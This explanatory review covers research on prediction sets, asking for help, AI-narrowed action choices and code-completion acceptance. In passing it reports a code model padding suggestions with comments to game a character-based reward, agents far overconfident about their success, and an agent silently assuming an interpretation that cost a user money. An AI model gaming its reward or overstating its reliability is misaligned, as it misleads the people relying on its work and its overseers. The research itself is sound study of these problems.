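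When the top answer is right, people only have to accept it, and each additional label gives them a chance to choose wrongly. But a wrong top answer can make people do worse than they would with no predictions. On hard altered images with shorter sets, people who saw the top answer scored 16.9%, while those who saw no predictions scored 23.6%.

The better display therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. On altered images, people scored about ten points lower with the set when the image was easy and about 19 points higher on average when it was hard. At those rates, sets are better overall only if more than about a third of the images are hard. In the experiment, half were. A system whose first choice is nearly always right would probably do better to show only that choice.

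On the ten images with the longest sets, people did about as well without any predictions (52.2%) as with sets (51.1%). People shown ten scored answers did much worse than those with no help, at 30.1%, and worse than those shown a single answer. The model's top ten included the right label for only two of these images. A single wrong answer may do less harm than ten because people are more willing to look for a label beyond those shown. On altered images, only 3% of people who saw a single answer took all their labels from the predictions shown, compared with 25% of those who saw ten answers and 48% of those who saw sets.

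There were only ten pictures of each type of hard altered image, so some of these differences may come from the particular pictures. For example, people who saw no predictions did much better on the images with longer sets (52.2%) than on those with shorter sets (23.6%), even though the model was less certain about the images with longer sets. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the cases that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the model too.

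The sets were also more reliable than the theory guarantees. The researchers found the threshold using 25,000 unaltered images, so the guarantee didn't apply to altered ones. The sets still contained the right label for 90% of the hard altered images in the experiment, because they grew much longer when the model was unsure. Zhang and colleagues found that about 80% was more typical of other selections of altered images. Sets that missed the right label more often might have lost their advantage.

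Participants offered to pay more for the displays than they had gained from them. Asked what they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images, they offered an average of $1.70 for the top answer, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.78 for sets. The displays had raised their earnings by about $0.86 to $0.98, and sets had raised them most.

### The missing comparison with recalibrated scores

Neither experiment compared sets against confidence scores that had been corrected in a similar way. Cresswell and colleagues showed no scores. Zhang and colleagues showed the model's own scores, which were fairly accurate on unaltered images but unreliable on altered ones. They leave a comparison with recalibrated scores to future work.

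This matters because conformal prediction uses additional data. The same 25,000 labelled images could instead have been used to recalibrate the scores, for example by temperature scaling, or to train a better model. A fair test would use these images in preparing every display. It would also include a set with recalibrated scores beside its labels, since sets can be shown with scores.

Recalibration might not have helped on the altered images, because it also relies on new cases resembling old ones. But when images are unfamiliar, a set can grow longer, while a single answer can only be shown with a lower score. It's still unclear whether people would respond better to a longer set or to a lower score.

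### No single best way to use a set

Someone who knows the calibrated probability of each outcome and how bad each mistake would be can work out which action has the lowest expected loss. Hullman and colleagues point out that people can't do the same with a prediction set, because it doesn't show which of its labels are more likely.

Suppose a doctor looks at a photo of a patient's skin and has to decide whether to refer the patient for a melanoma test. In the clinic, 50% of such patients have eczema, 49% have psoriasis and 1% have melanoma. Missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so the doctor should refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The model returns the set "psoriasis, melanoma" with 95% coverage. These numbers are invented, but the doctor could reason in any of the following ways, all of which Hullman and colleagues discuss:

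| How the doctor uses the set | Chance of melanoma | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the 95% between the two labels in line with how common they are | 1.9% | Don't refer |
| Treats the two labels as equally likely | 50% | Refer |
| Guards against the worst label in the set | Not needed | Refer |
| Recalls how often this set meant melanoma in the past | Depends on past cases | Depends on past cases |

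The last method is the best of the four if the doctor has only the set to rely on. If 10% of past cases with this set were melanoma, the doctor should refer the patient. But few people have seen enough cases to know such figures, and a calibrated 10% probability of melanoma would have given the doctor the same information directly.

The best way to use a set is clear for people who know only its coverage and want the best result they can guarantee at that rate. According to a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, they should treat the labels in the set as the only possibilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This could suit a doctor who wants to rule out dangerous conditions, but it would be a poor rule for everyday choices, where guarding against every possibility means giving up too much.

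People use sets in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of the people shown sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them. Another 23% said they formed their own view first and then checked it against the set.

The critique doesn't show that probabilities work better in practice. Hullman and colleagues accept that people may not make ideal use of any display, and earlier experiments with confidence scores give plenty of examples. A set can also help for reasons unrelated to probability, by narrowing 1,000 labels to a number someone has time to consider. But designers can't predict how much a set will help without knowing how people will use it, so results from one experiment may not carry over to another task.

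Hullman and colleagues also question accuracy as a measure of good decisions. Both experiments counted every wrong label as equally bad, but some of a doctor's mistakes do much more harm than others. A sensible decision can also turn out badly by chance. And if people have no information that the model lacks, using the model alone should give the best decisions, as it did on two of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks.

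### Forcing people to choose from the set

Designers can restrict people to choosing from the shortlist. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared this strict rule with a lenient one that also offered the option "Other". They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photos into 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the model's top answer was right 84.8% of the time.

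People were more accurate under the strict rule at every error rate the researchers used within the range they considered competitive. The strict rule guarantees a mistake whenever the set leaves out the right answer, but people have to be very good at noticing when the set is wrong to benefit from answering outside it. If sets contain the right answer for 95 out of 100 photos, choosing an answer outside the set can help on only five photos and is always a mistake on the other 95.

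Cresswell and colleagues' participants were free to answer from outside the sets they were shown, and they did so about as often as the sets missed the correct answer. On emotions, for instance, they chose from the set 92% of the time, the same as its stated coverage. That is a sensible overall level of trust, but it doesn't mean they left the set when it was wrong.

The strict rule makes the choice of error rate more important. A low error rate gives long sets that usually include the right answer but are harder to choose from. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more likely to pick the right answer from a shorter set that contained it, except on very easy photos. The best error rate is therefore the one that makes people most accurate, which need not be a conventional figure such as 5%.

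Finding the best threshold by trial and error could take many answers, because 120 past photos allow 120 different thresholds. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed this up by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any shorter set that still contained it. They also assume that someone who misses the right answer in a set would have missed it in any longer one. Each answer then settles the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers can cover all 120. In tests on the collected data, methods that used this assumption lost much less accuracy while searching than methods without it.

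The experiment can support the assumption only on average. Nobody can check it for a single person and photo, because the same person can't answer the same question with two different sets without the first attempt affecting the second.

### The people a strict rule makes worse off

A rule that raises average accuracy can still turn some right answers into wrong ones. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines *counterfactual harm* as the share of cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

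Suppose 100 people each label a photo alone, and we then check what a strict system would have shown them. These numbers are invented:

| | Set contains the right answer | Set leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 73 | 3 |
| Person wrong alone | 22 | 2 |

The strict system would certainly harm the three people who were right about photos for which the set leaves out the answer. If a set that contains the right answer never makes anyone worse, the harm is exactly 3%. If we assume only that such sets don't make people worse on average, the harm could be anywhere from 3% to 25%, because the system might correct all 22 people in the bottom left cell and mislead 22 of the 73 above them, leaving their average accuracy unchanged. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide in real data too.

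Under the stronger assumption, a version of conformal prediction can keep the harm below a chosen limit. It works much like the method for coverage, except that the past cases also include the answers people gave without help. A set counts as a failure only if it leaves out a correct answer that the person had given on their own.

Straitouri and colleagues applied this to the distorted photos with five classifiers. Every system that left out any categories caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. Designers therefore must choose between the highest average accuracy and a lower risk of overruling someone who was right.

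These experiments tested members of the public on ordinary photos. For evidence from medicine, Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a single suggestion would have worked as well, or whether a strict rule would have improved or worsened their diagnoses.

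### Newer models and sets that people help to build

These trials used old models. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used an image classifier designed in 2014, Zhang and colleagues used one designed in 2016, and Cresswell and colleagues used models from 2019 and 2021. A better model can change the results. Cresswell and colleagues also tested a weaker object recogniser, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the original. The stronger model helped people much more when they saw variable sets than when they saw lists of three, because it produced more sets with a single label. With a current model, variable sets might therefore beat fixed lists by more but differ less from a single answer.

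Some newer work uses current types of model but relies on simulations. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) uses a conformal method and a model that handles images and text to write guidance for doctors instead of listing labels. The guidance improved decisions in a simulated scenario, and the researchers plan a larger study with people.

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, simulated teams whose members each had to choose from the same set of labels. Their method picks team members for each image, using records of which labels each person tends to confuse, and it did better than choosing members at random. The simulation used labels that people had given without seeing any set. To predict what those people would choose from a set, they assumed that removing some options leaves people's relative preferences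 among the others unchanged. When Straitouri and colleagues checked a similar model against real choices from sets, the predicted accuracy followed the same trend as the real accuracy, but the two differed.

People can also help build the set. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have a person propose a set, and the AI then removes unlikely labels and adds likely ones that the person missed. It uses separate probability thresholds for keeping and adding labels. For example, it might keep any proposed city with a probability of at least 5% and add any other city with at least 30%. If someone proposes York and Liverpool, and the model gives Glasgow 60%, York 30% and Liverpool 2%, the final set is Glasgow and York.

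The two bars come from past cases, as the threshold for the quiz questions did. The bar for keeping labels comes from cases where the person's set contained the right answer, and the bar for adding labels comes from cases where the set didn't contain it. The first bar guarantees a limit on how often the AI removes a right answer that the person proposed, and the second guarantees how often it recovers one that the person missed. The first guarantee addresses the main danger of a strict rule. Because the person answers first, the model's suggestions can't influence their proposal for that case.

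Over time, though, people may learn what the AI tends to catch and change what they propose, so that old cases no longer resemble new ones. Noorani and colleagues therefore also offer a version that adjusts the bars after every case. They tested the approach on images, numerical predictions and written medical cases, with models that included large language models. With suitable settings, the joint sets contained the right answer more often than the person's or the AI's own sets, or were shorter, or both. The tests did not measure which answer people would then choose from the sets.

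## When should a system offer a choice of actions?

A system should offer a choice when the harm from the mistakes this is likely to prevent outweighs the time spent asking. Robots that asked for help only when a calibrated shortlist held several options succeeded as often as robots using a simpler rule, and needed less help. In one large experiment, people also did better when an AI narrowed the set of actions they could choose from. There is much less evidence that a model's own score predicts which actions people will accept, and people may accept actions that aren't useful.

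### When a question costs less than a mistake

A wrong answer on a screen does no harm until someone relies on it, but a wrong action takes effect at once. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send a file to Alex, and the address book lists a colleague and a client with that name. The assistant's top candidate is the colleague. If p is the chance that this is right, and asking would settle the matter, it is better to send the file without asking when

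(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

which is the same as

p > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

Say that p is 80% and a question takes a minute of the user's time. The right choice then depends on the file (all these numbers are invented):

| File | Cost of the wrong Alex | Confidence needed | Best choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch menu | 2 minutes | 50% | Send |
| Draft report | 10 minutes | 90% | Ask |
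| Salary list | 1,000 minutes | 99.9% | Ask |

Overconfidence makes the system ask too rarely. If the assistant estimates a 95% chance of being right about the draft report when the true chance is 80%, it expects to lose an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes to mistakes per report. That is less than the 1 minute it takes to ask, so it sends the report without asking. The true average is 2 minutes. Over 100 such reports, mistakes would take 200 minutes, while asking every time would take 100. The decisions about the lunch menu and the salary list don't change, because 80% and 95% fall on the same side of the threshold in each case.

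Real gaps between predicted and actual success can be much wider. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% chance of success. An agent that gave every task a 77% chance would act without asking whenever asking was more than 23% as bad as failing. With a true success rate of 22%, it should do so only when asking is more than 78% as bad as failing.

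Agents are also poor at noticing what they don't know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for missing details. With training, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training.

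Models can also ask for help when they shouldn't. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models consult an expert in exchange for a score penalty. All seven sometimes did so even when consulting guaranteed a lower score, and at the highest penalty their consultation rates ranged from 21% to 94%. Simply making models ask more would therefore make some of them worse.

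### When asking would change the result

The rule above assumes that asking always leads to the right action. If it does so only with probability h, asking is worthwhile when

(h − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

If the user picks the right Alex 95% of the time, asking who should get the draft report saves an average of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 minutes, which is more than the question takes. At 85%, asking saves only half a minute, so the assistant should send the report without asking, even though it is just 80% sure which Alex is right. People usually know which Alex they meant, so h is high for questions about their intentions, but it can be much lower for questions of fact, such as which diagnosis is right.

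A question can be useless even when the system is very unsure. If someone asks for a soda and would be equally happy with Coke or Sprite, asking which one improves nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general principle that an answer has no positive value if it wouldn't change the system's beliefs, what it is allowed to do, or the value of its later actions. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a procedure. The agent lists possible questions, calculates how much each would improve its decision on average, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

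In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to any kind of help, including tools and extra evidence. They measure *missed support*, which is how often an agent acts alone when help would have materially improved its output. They prove that an agent limits missed support with the fewest requests by asking for help whenever the chance that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold. An agent's confidence in its answer is only a proxy for that chance, because an agent can be unsure about something that no available helper knows either.

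An agent can learn whether help would have mattered only by getting it. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore also seeks help at random in a small share of the cases below the threshold, and uses the results to improve its scores. They tested it with three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. In all 12 combinations of model and task, the learned scores led to fewer requests than the models' own decisions about when to ask, for the same rate of missed support. Raw self-confidence sometimes led to fewer requests than the models' own decisions and sometimes to many more.

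### Robots that ask for help

The downsides of asking and of acting wrongly are hard to quantify, so another approach is to set an acceptable failure rate and ask as rarely as possible while meeting it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for robots as KnowNo, and was the first to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot directed by a language model should ask a person.

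Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model sees the five options as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. Every option is now one token long, so wordy plans no longer lose out to short ones.
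3. The system keeps every option that scores above a threshold, which it has set from past scenarios with known right answers, in the same way as for the shortlists of labels.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options and asks them to choose.

If the threshold is 0.30, and the plastic bowl scores 0.46 and the metal one 0.38, the robot asks. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and that option scored 0.90, the robot would go ahead.

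The guarantee follows from step 4. If people always choose correctly when the right option is on the list, the robot's plan fails only when the list leaves that option out. Lists with 85% coverage therefore give correct plans at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues also wanted to be 99% sure that this guarantee would hold with the particular past cases they had collected. With 400 cases, this means setting the threshold as if the target were about 89%.

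If each step in a five-step plan had an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole plan would be right only 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore gives each past task the lowest score among its correct steps and sets the threshold from these scores, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

The main comparison was with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until their total reaches a target. In the bowl example, the top two options add up to 0.84, so a target of 0.85 would bring in a third option that nobody needs. Ren and colleagues adjusted this rule's target so that it produced right plans as often as KnowNo in simulation, then ran both on a real robot in an office kitchen:

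| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adding up scores | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

On a second task, sorting food according to someone's tastes, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for the simpler rule, and the plans were again equally good.

The help rates are high partly because the researchers made many instructions ambiguous on purpose. For every 100 tasks in the kitchen, KnowNo completed 25 more than a robot that never asked for help, and it made 67 requests for help, or about 2.7 for each additional task. By the rule for the draft report, asking is worthwhile if a failed task is more than 2.7 times as bad as a question.

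Ren and colleagues also tried asking the language model directly whether it was certain. This worked fairly well at some success rates, but it gave users no way to choose the rate. Asking the model to write out the set of plausible options performed worst in their simulations.

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to favour options D and E over A and B whatever they contained. With this model, KnowNo's plans were still right 87% of the time, but KnowNo needed help in 86% of cases.

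The guarantee covers only the plan. The robot can still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping the bowl, which is why completed tasks fall 11 points short of right plans in the table. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that people answer correctly. If they chose wrongly in 5% of requests, the kitchen robot's rate of right plans would drop by up to three points. A single failure rate also counts all mistakes equally, although a metal bowl in a microwave could start a fire and an apple in the wrong bin hardly matters. Designers could calibrate dangerous tasks separately with a stricter target, but the robot would then ask more questions.

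Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions robots ask. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams. Treating a team as one large robot quickly becomes unworkable, since if each of three robots has ten possible actions, the team has 1,000 joint actions. Instead, the robots choose in turn, each with its own shortlist. This led to fewer requests for help, and users could see which robot was unsure. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller shortlists, which also reduced how often robots asked for help.

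### Narrowing the actions a person can take

In KnowNo the robot acts with a person's help, but an AI can also use the same kind of shortlist to remove bad options before a person acts. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game.

The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them burning. Each turn, the player puts out the fire on one tile, while the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. An AI trained on the game scores every burning tile by how useful it would be to put it out. The system rescales these scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose only tiles that score within a margin ε of the best, and the rest appear faded.

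Suppose five burning tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0, and ε is 0.10. The player can choose either of the first two. With ε at 0 the AI in effect plays alone, and with ε at 1 the player can choose any tile. The system also gives every tile except the best a small random boost, so the player can choose the tile at 0.88 about one time in 20. The boost makes average results change smoothly as ε changes, so an algorithm can find a good setting without testing every value thoroughly.

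At the best setting, around 0.10, people choosing from the AI's shortlist earned an average reward 29.65% higher than when they played freely and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. Rewards in this game are negative, with roughly one point lost for each tile that catches fire. If people alone lost 100 points, the AI alone would lose about 72, and people choosing from its shortlist about 70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the AI, though people added a little.

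The gain over the AI was statistically significant, and several settings produced a gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because picking the best of many settings after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a small advantage. In principle, the best setting can't be worse on average than the person or the AI alone, since one end of the scale is the same as the person acting alone and the other is the same as the AI acting alone. Designers still have to find that setting, and it may be different for other players or another AI.

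This was one toy game, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge. It had few, distinct actions, and the same ε applied to every situation, however reliable the AI's scores were there. The AI also had complete information about the board. Real firefighters might know that one tile contains a hospital, and a system without that information could fade out the tile they most need to save.

That loss of freedom is the main objection to using strict action sets outside a game. Earlier systems for sequential decisions gave advice that people could ignore, but a strict action set makes a good action unavailable if the AI scores it badly. A restriction can therefore improve most decisions and still do harm overall. If it gains one point in each of 99 decisions but blocks an action worth 200 points in the hundredth, the net loss is 101 points. In the photo-labelling experiments, people did better without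 the option to answer outside the set, but every wrong label counted equally. Where a few mistakes would be far more serious than the rest, an override could be worth having even if people usually misuse it.

### Which suggested actions people accept

Code completion provides the most data on how people accept or reject suggested actions. As a programmer types, the editor shows a suggestion in grey, and pressing the tab key inserts it. The editor can also show nothing, which is often best because a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer.

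The editor company Cursor describes a rule for this choice in Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. This is the ask-or-act calculation again, with an interruption costing a third as much as an accepted suggestion gains. After training with a more elaborate reward of this kind, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw a fifth fewer.

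There is little direct evidence that a model's own probability for a text predicts whether people will accept it, and none of the above requires that it does. The probability is some guide to correctness. According to *Deep Learning-based Code Completion* (2025), when models' confidence was above 0.90, they usually gave the right completion in more than 70% of cases. But in an experiment with 30 programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) found that highlighting the tokens a separate model predicted people would edit led to faster work and more targeted changes. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probability did not bring the same benefit. Similarly, for GPT-3's explanations, a filter trained on people's votes chose better than likelihood did.

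Acceptance may depend more on the person than on the suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion when they had accepted more in the previous week, and when more had been accepted in the same project that week. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the code before it made no significant difference. A predictor based mainly on these histories was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The researchers didn't include the model's confidence as a feature, so the study doesn't show how much it would have added. A developer's history also doesn't help a system choose between two suggestions for the same developer at the same moment.

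Experiments that offer two suggestions at once come closer to testing a ranking. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,000 choices between pairs of completions inside a code editor. However, people may take the first completion without comparing it with the second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore keeps only the cases where the developer chose the second. This makes it more likely that the developer looked at both, but it discards every case where the first was better.

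### Accepted suggestions are not always useful ones

A system can raise its acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested filters in JetBrains code editors that hid suggestions users seemed likely to reject. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. The falls were not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group, though tests on past data also pointed to a loss.

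Aiming for acceptance can also change what a model suggests. The first version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, aimed for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company now also counts the characters that people accept and keep. Suppose people accept a 10-character suggestion 60% of the time and keep all of it, and accept an 80-character one 30% of the time and keep half. The short one is accepted twice as often, but it contributes an average of 6 characters, compared with 12 for the long one. However, counting characters rewards length. In an early round of training, GitHub's model learned to pad its suggestions with comments, so the company added penalties for this.

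*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a rejected suggestion can still help. It might remind a programmer of a function's name even though the rest is wrong. An accepted suggestion can do harm if it contains a fault that someone has to find later.

People's impressions are not enough to show whether a system helps them, because acceptance is more closely related to how productive they feel than to how productive they are. De Moor and colleagues cite an early 2025 trial of AI tools in which experienced developers believed they were working about 20% faster but were about 20% slower. The slowdown may not apply to newer tools, but the researchers could detect the gap between belief and performance only because they timed the work.

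## Do several answers help when there is no fixed list of options?

Seeing several written answers can make people less likely to follow a model, but it doesn't reliably help them notice when the model is wrong. In two experiments, disagreement between answers reduced people's reliance on right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The clearest benefit was in a study of data analysis, where seeing several results kept people from settling on an extreme one. Most studies found little benefit from showing more than two or three alternatives.

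### Why written answers are harder to compare

The labels in a prediction set are short and distinct, and usually only one is right. Written answers can be partly right or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, so a user may have to judge them sentence by sentence.

The answers also overlap. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 20 questions several times each, sometimes rewording the question or asking whether the answer was correct. They compared 60 pairs of replies. Some pairs differed in their main answer and others in their supporting details, but the most common difference was in wording alone. A second answer that differs only in wording takes time to read and adds no information.

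All the answers may also be wrong. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong. If its errors were independent, three answers to the same question would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. If it made the same mistake every time, all three would be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible.

Finally, reading takes time. At 240 words a minute, one 180-word answer takes 45 seconds and three take more than two minutes.

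How useful the alternatives are also depends on what they disagree about:

| Difference | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | One answer says that Britain has the most Nobel laureates in science in Europe, and another says Germany | Knowledge or a way to check |
| Interpretation | One ticket price assumes that a school group lives locally, and another doesn't | Knowledge of their own situation |
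| Taste | One poster is sparse and another is busy | A sense of what they like |

The ticket example comes from *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026). A teacher asks an AI agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes the children all live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the price against the website, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. Checking the agent's work couldn't reveal the problem, but a second price for non-residents would have.

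### When answers disagree about facts

Lee and colleagues tested the Nobel question on 252 people. Participants gave their own answer first, then read one, two or three passages adapted from ChatGPT's replies. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was right, or Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

When the passages disagreed, people rated the AI 0.16 standard deviations less capable. Their average comprehension was about the same either way. But after adjusting for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct, Lee and colleagues estimated that disagreement raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations. In separate analyses, the benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. One possible reason is that three passages always have a majority to follow. One participant felt confident because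 two of the three passages mentioned Germany.

The benefit is less certain than these estimates suggest. Passages agreed only when they were all correct or all wrong, so no agreeing set had the same share of correct passages as a disagreeing set. Adjusting for that share therefore requires assumptions about how it affects people. The comprehension score also rose with the share of correct passages, so it partly measured whether people ended up with correct information.

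The researchers also resampled their data to estimate the effects for models that are right 50% to 98% of the time. Compared with one passage, two slightly raised comprehension at every level of accuracy, and three lowered it. The gain from two passages grew with the model's accuracy. Reading the same right answer twice is a more likely explanation for this than seeing answers disagree, because if a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 4% of pairs disagree. Both two and three passages lowered people's opinion of the AI. With two, this effect shrank as accuracy rose, but with three it changed little, so a third passage could make people distrust even a very accurate model.

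The most informative results are about people whose first answer differed from that of most passages. These are the numbers who switched to the majority's answer:

| Passages shown | Person wrong, majority right | Person right, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The groups are small, especially in the last column, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

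Contradictions within a single answer may have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each and showed them a prepared AI reply to every question. Half of the replies were wrong. One wrong reply said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

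People agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation, and 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions roughly cancelled the extra trust that an explanation creates, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues didn't add the contradictions deliberately. They occurred in three of the 12 wrong explanations, and people may have found those three answers easier to doubt for other reasons. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions also put people off right answers, though Lee and colleagues' results suggest they might.

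Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When there was no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of AI products. Also, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. But a source can provide evidence that the model's answers don't contain, whereas a second answer from the same model may repeat its mistake.

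### Advice from several AIs

People can also get alternatives by asking several AIs. This can lead to *conformity*, where people change their judgement to match a group's. They may believe the group knows better or feel pressure to go along with it.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied both possibilities with 348 participants. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each case, they made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change it. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons given with its advice. People's first predictions were right 64% of the time.

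Three AIs helped slightly more than one on two of the subjects. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no significant difference on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any subject, but with only about 30 people in each group, this doesn't prove that three are better than five.

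When people's first prediction differed from the majority of three AIs, they were much more likely to switch if the AIs were unanimous. These are the average rates of switching:

| Subject | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

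The rates varied a lot between people, but the pattern was the same as with the Nobel passages. Dissent made people switch less often, by a similar amount whether the majority was right or wrong.

Following unanimous advice can still be sensible. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are right about 93% of the time when they agree. These AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they weren't independent, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. People may not have felt much pressure to conform, as they rated it between 1.1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, though a few said they felt they had to go along with the majority.

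With five AIs, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. People's accuracy improved after they saw a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion. A 3–2 split was also less informative, because even if the AIs had been independent, the majority would have been right only 70% of the time, the same as one AI.

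In a second experiment, 88 new people received advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed the advice.

### When answers depend on interpretation

Analysing data involves many choices, such as which statistical method to use and which other factors to take into account. Different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions, and an agent that reports only one analysis hides this.

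Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether showing the alternatives helps. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and asked each of them whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and either three or all nine for the other. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results.

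The researchers measured how far each person moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Showing several analyses reduced the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28. Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results.

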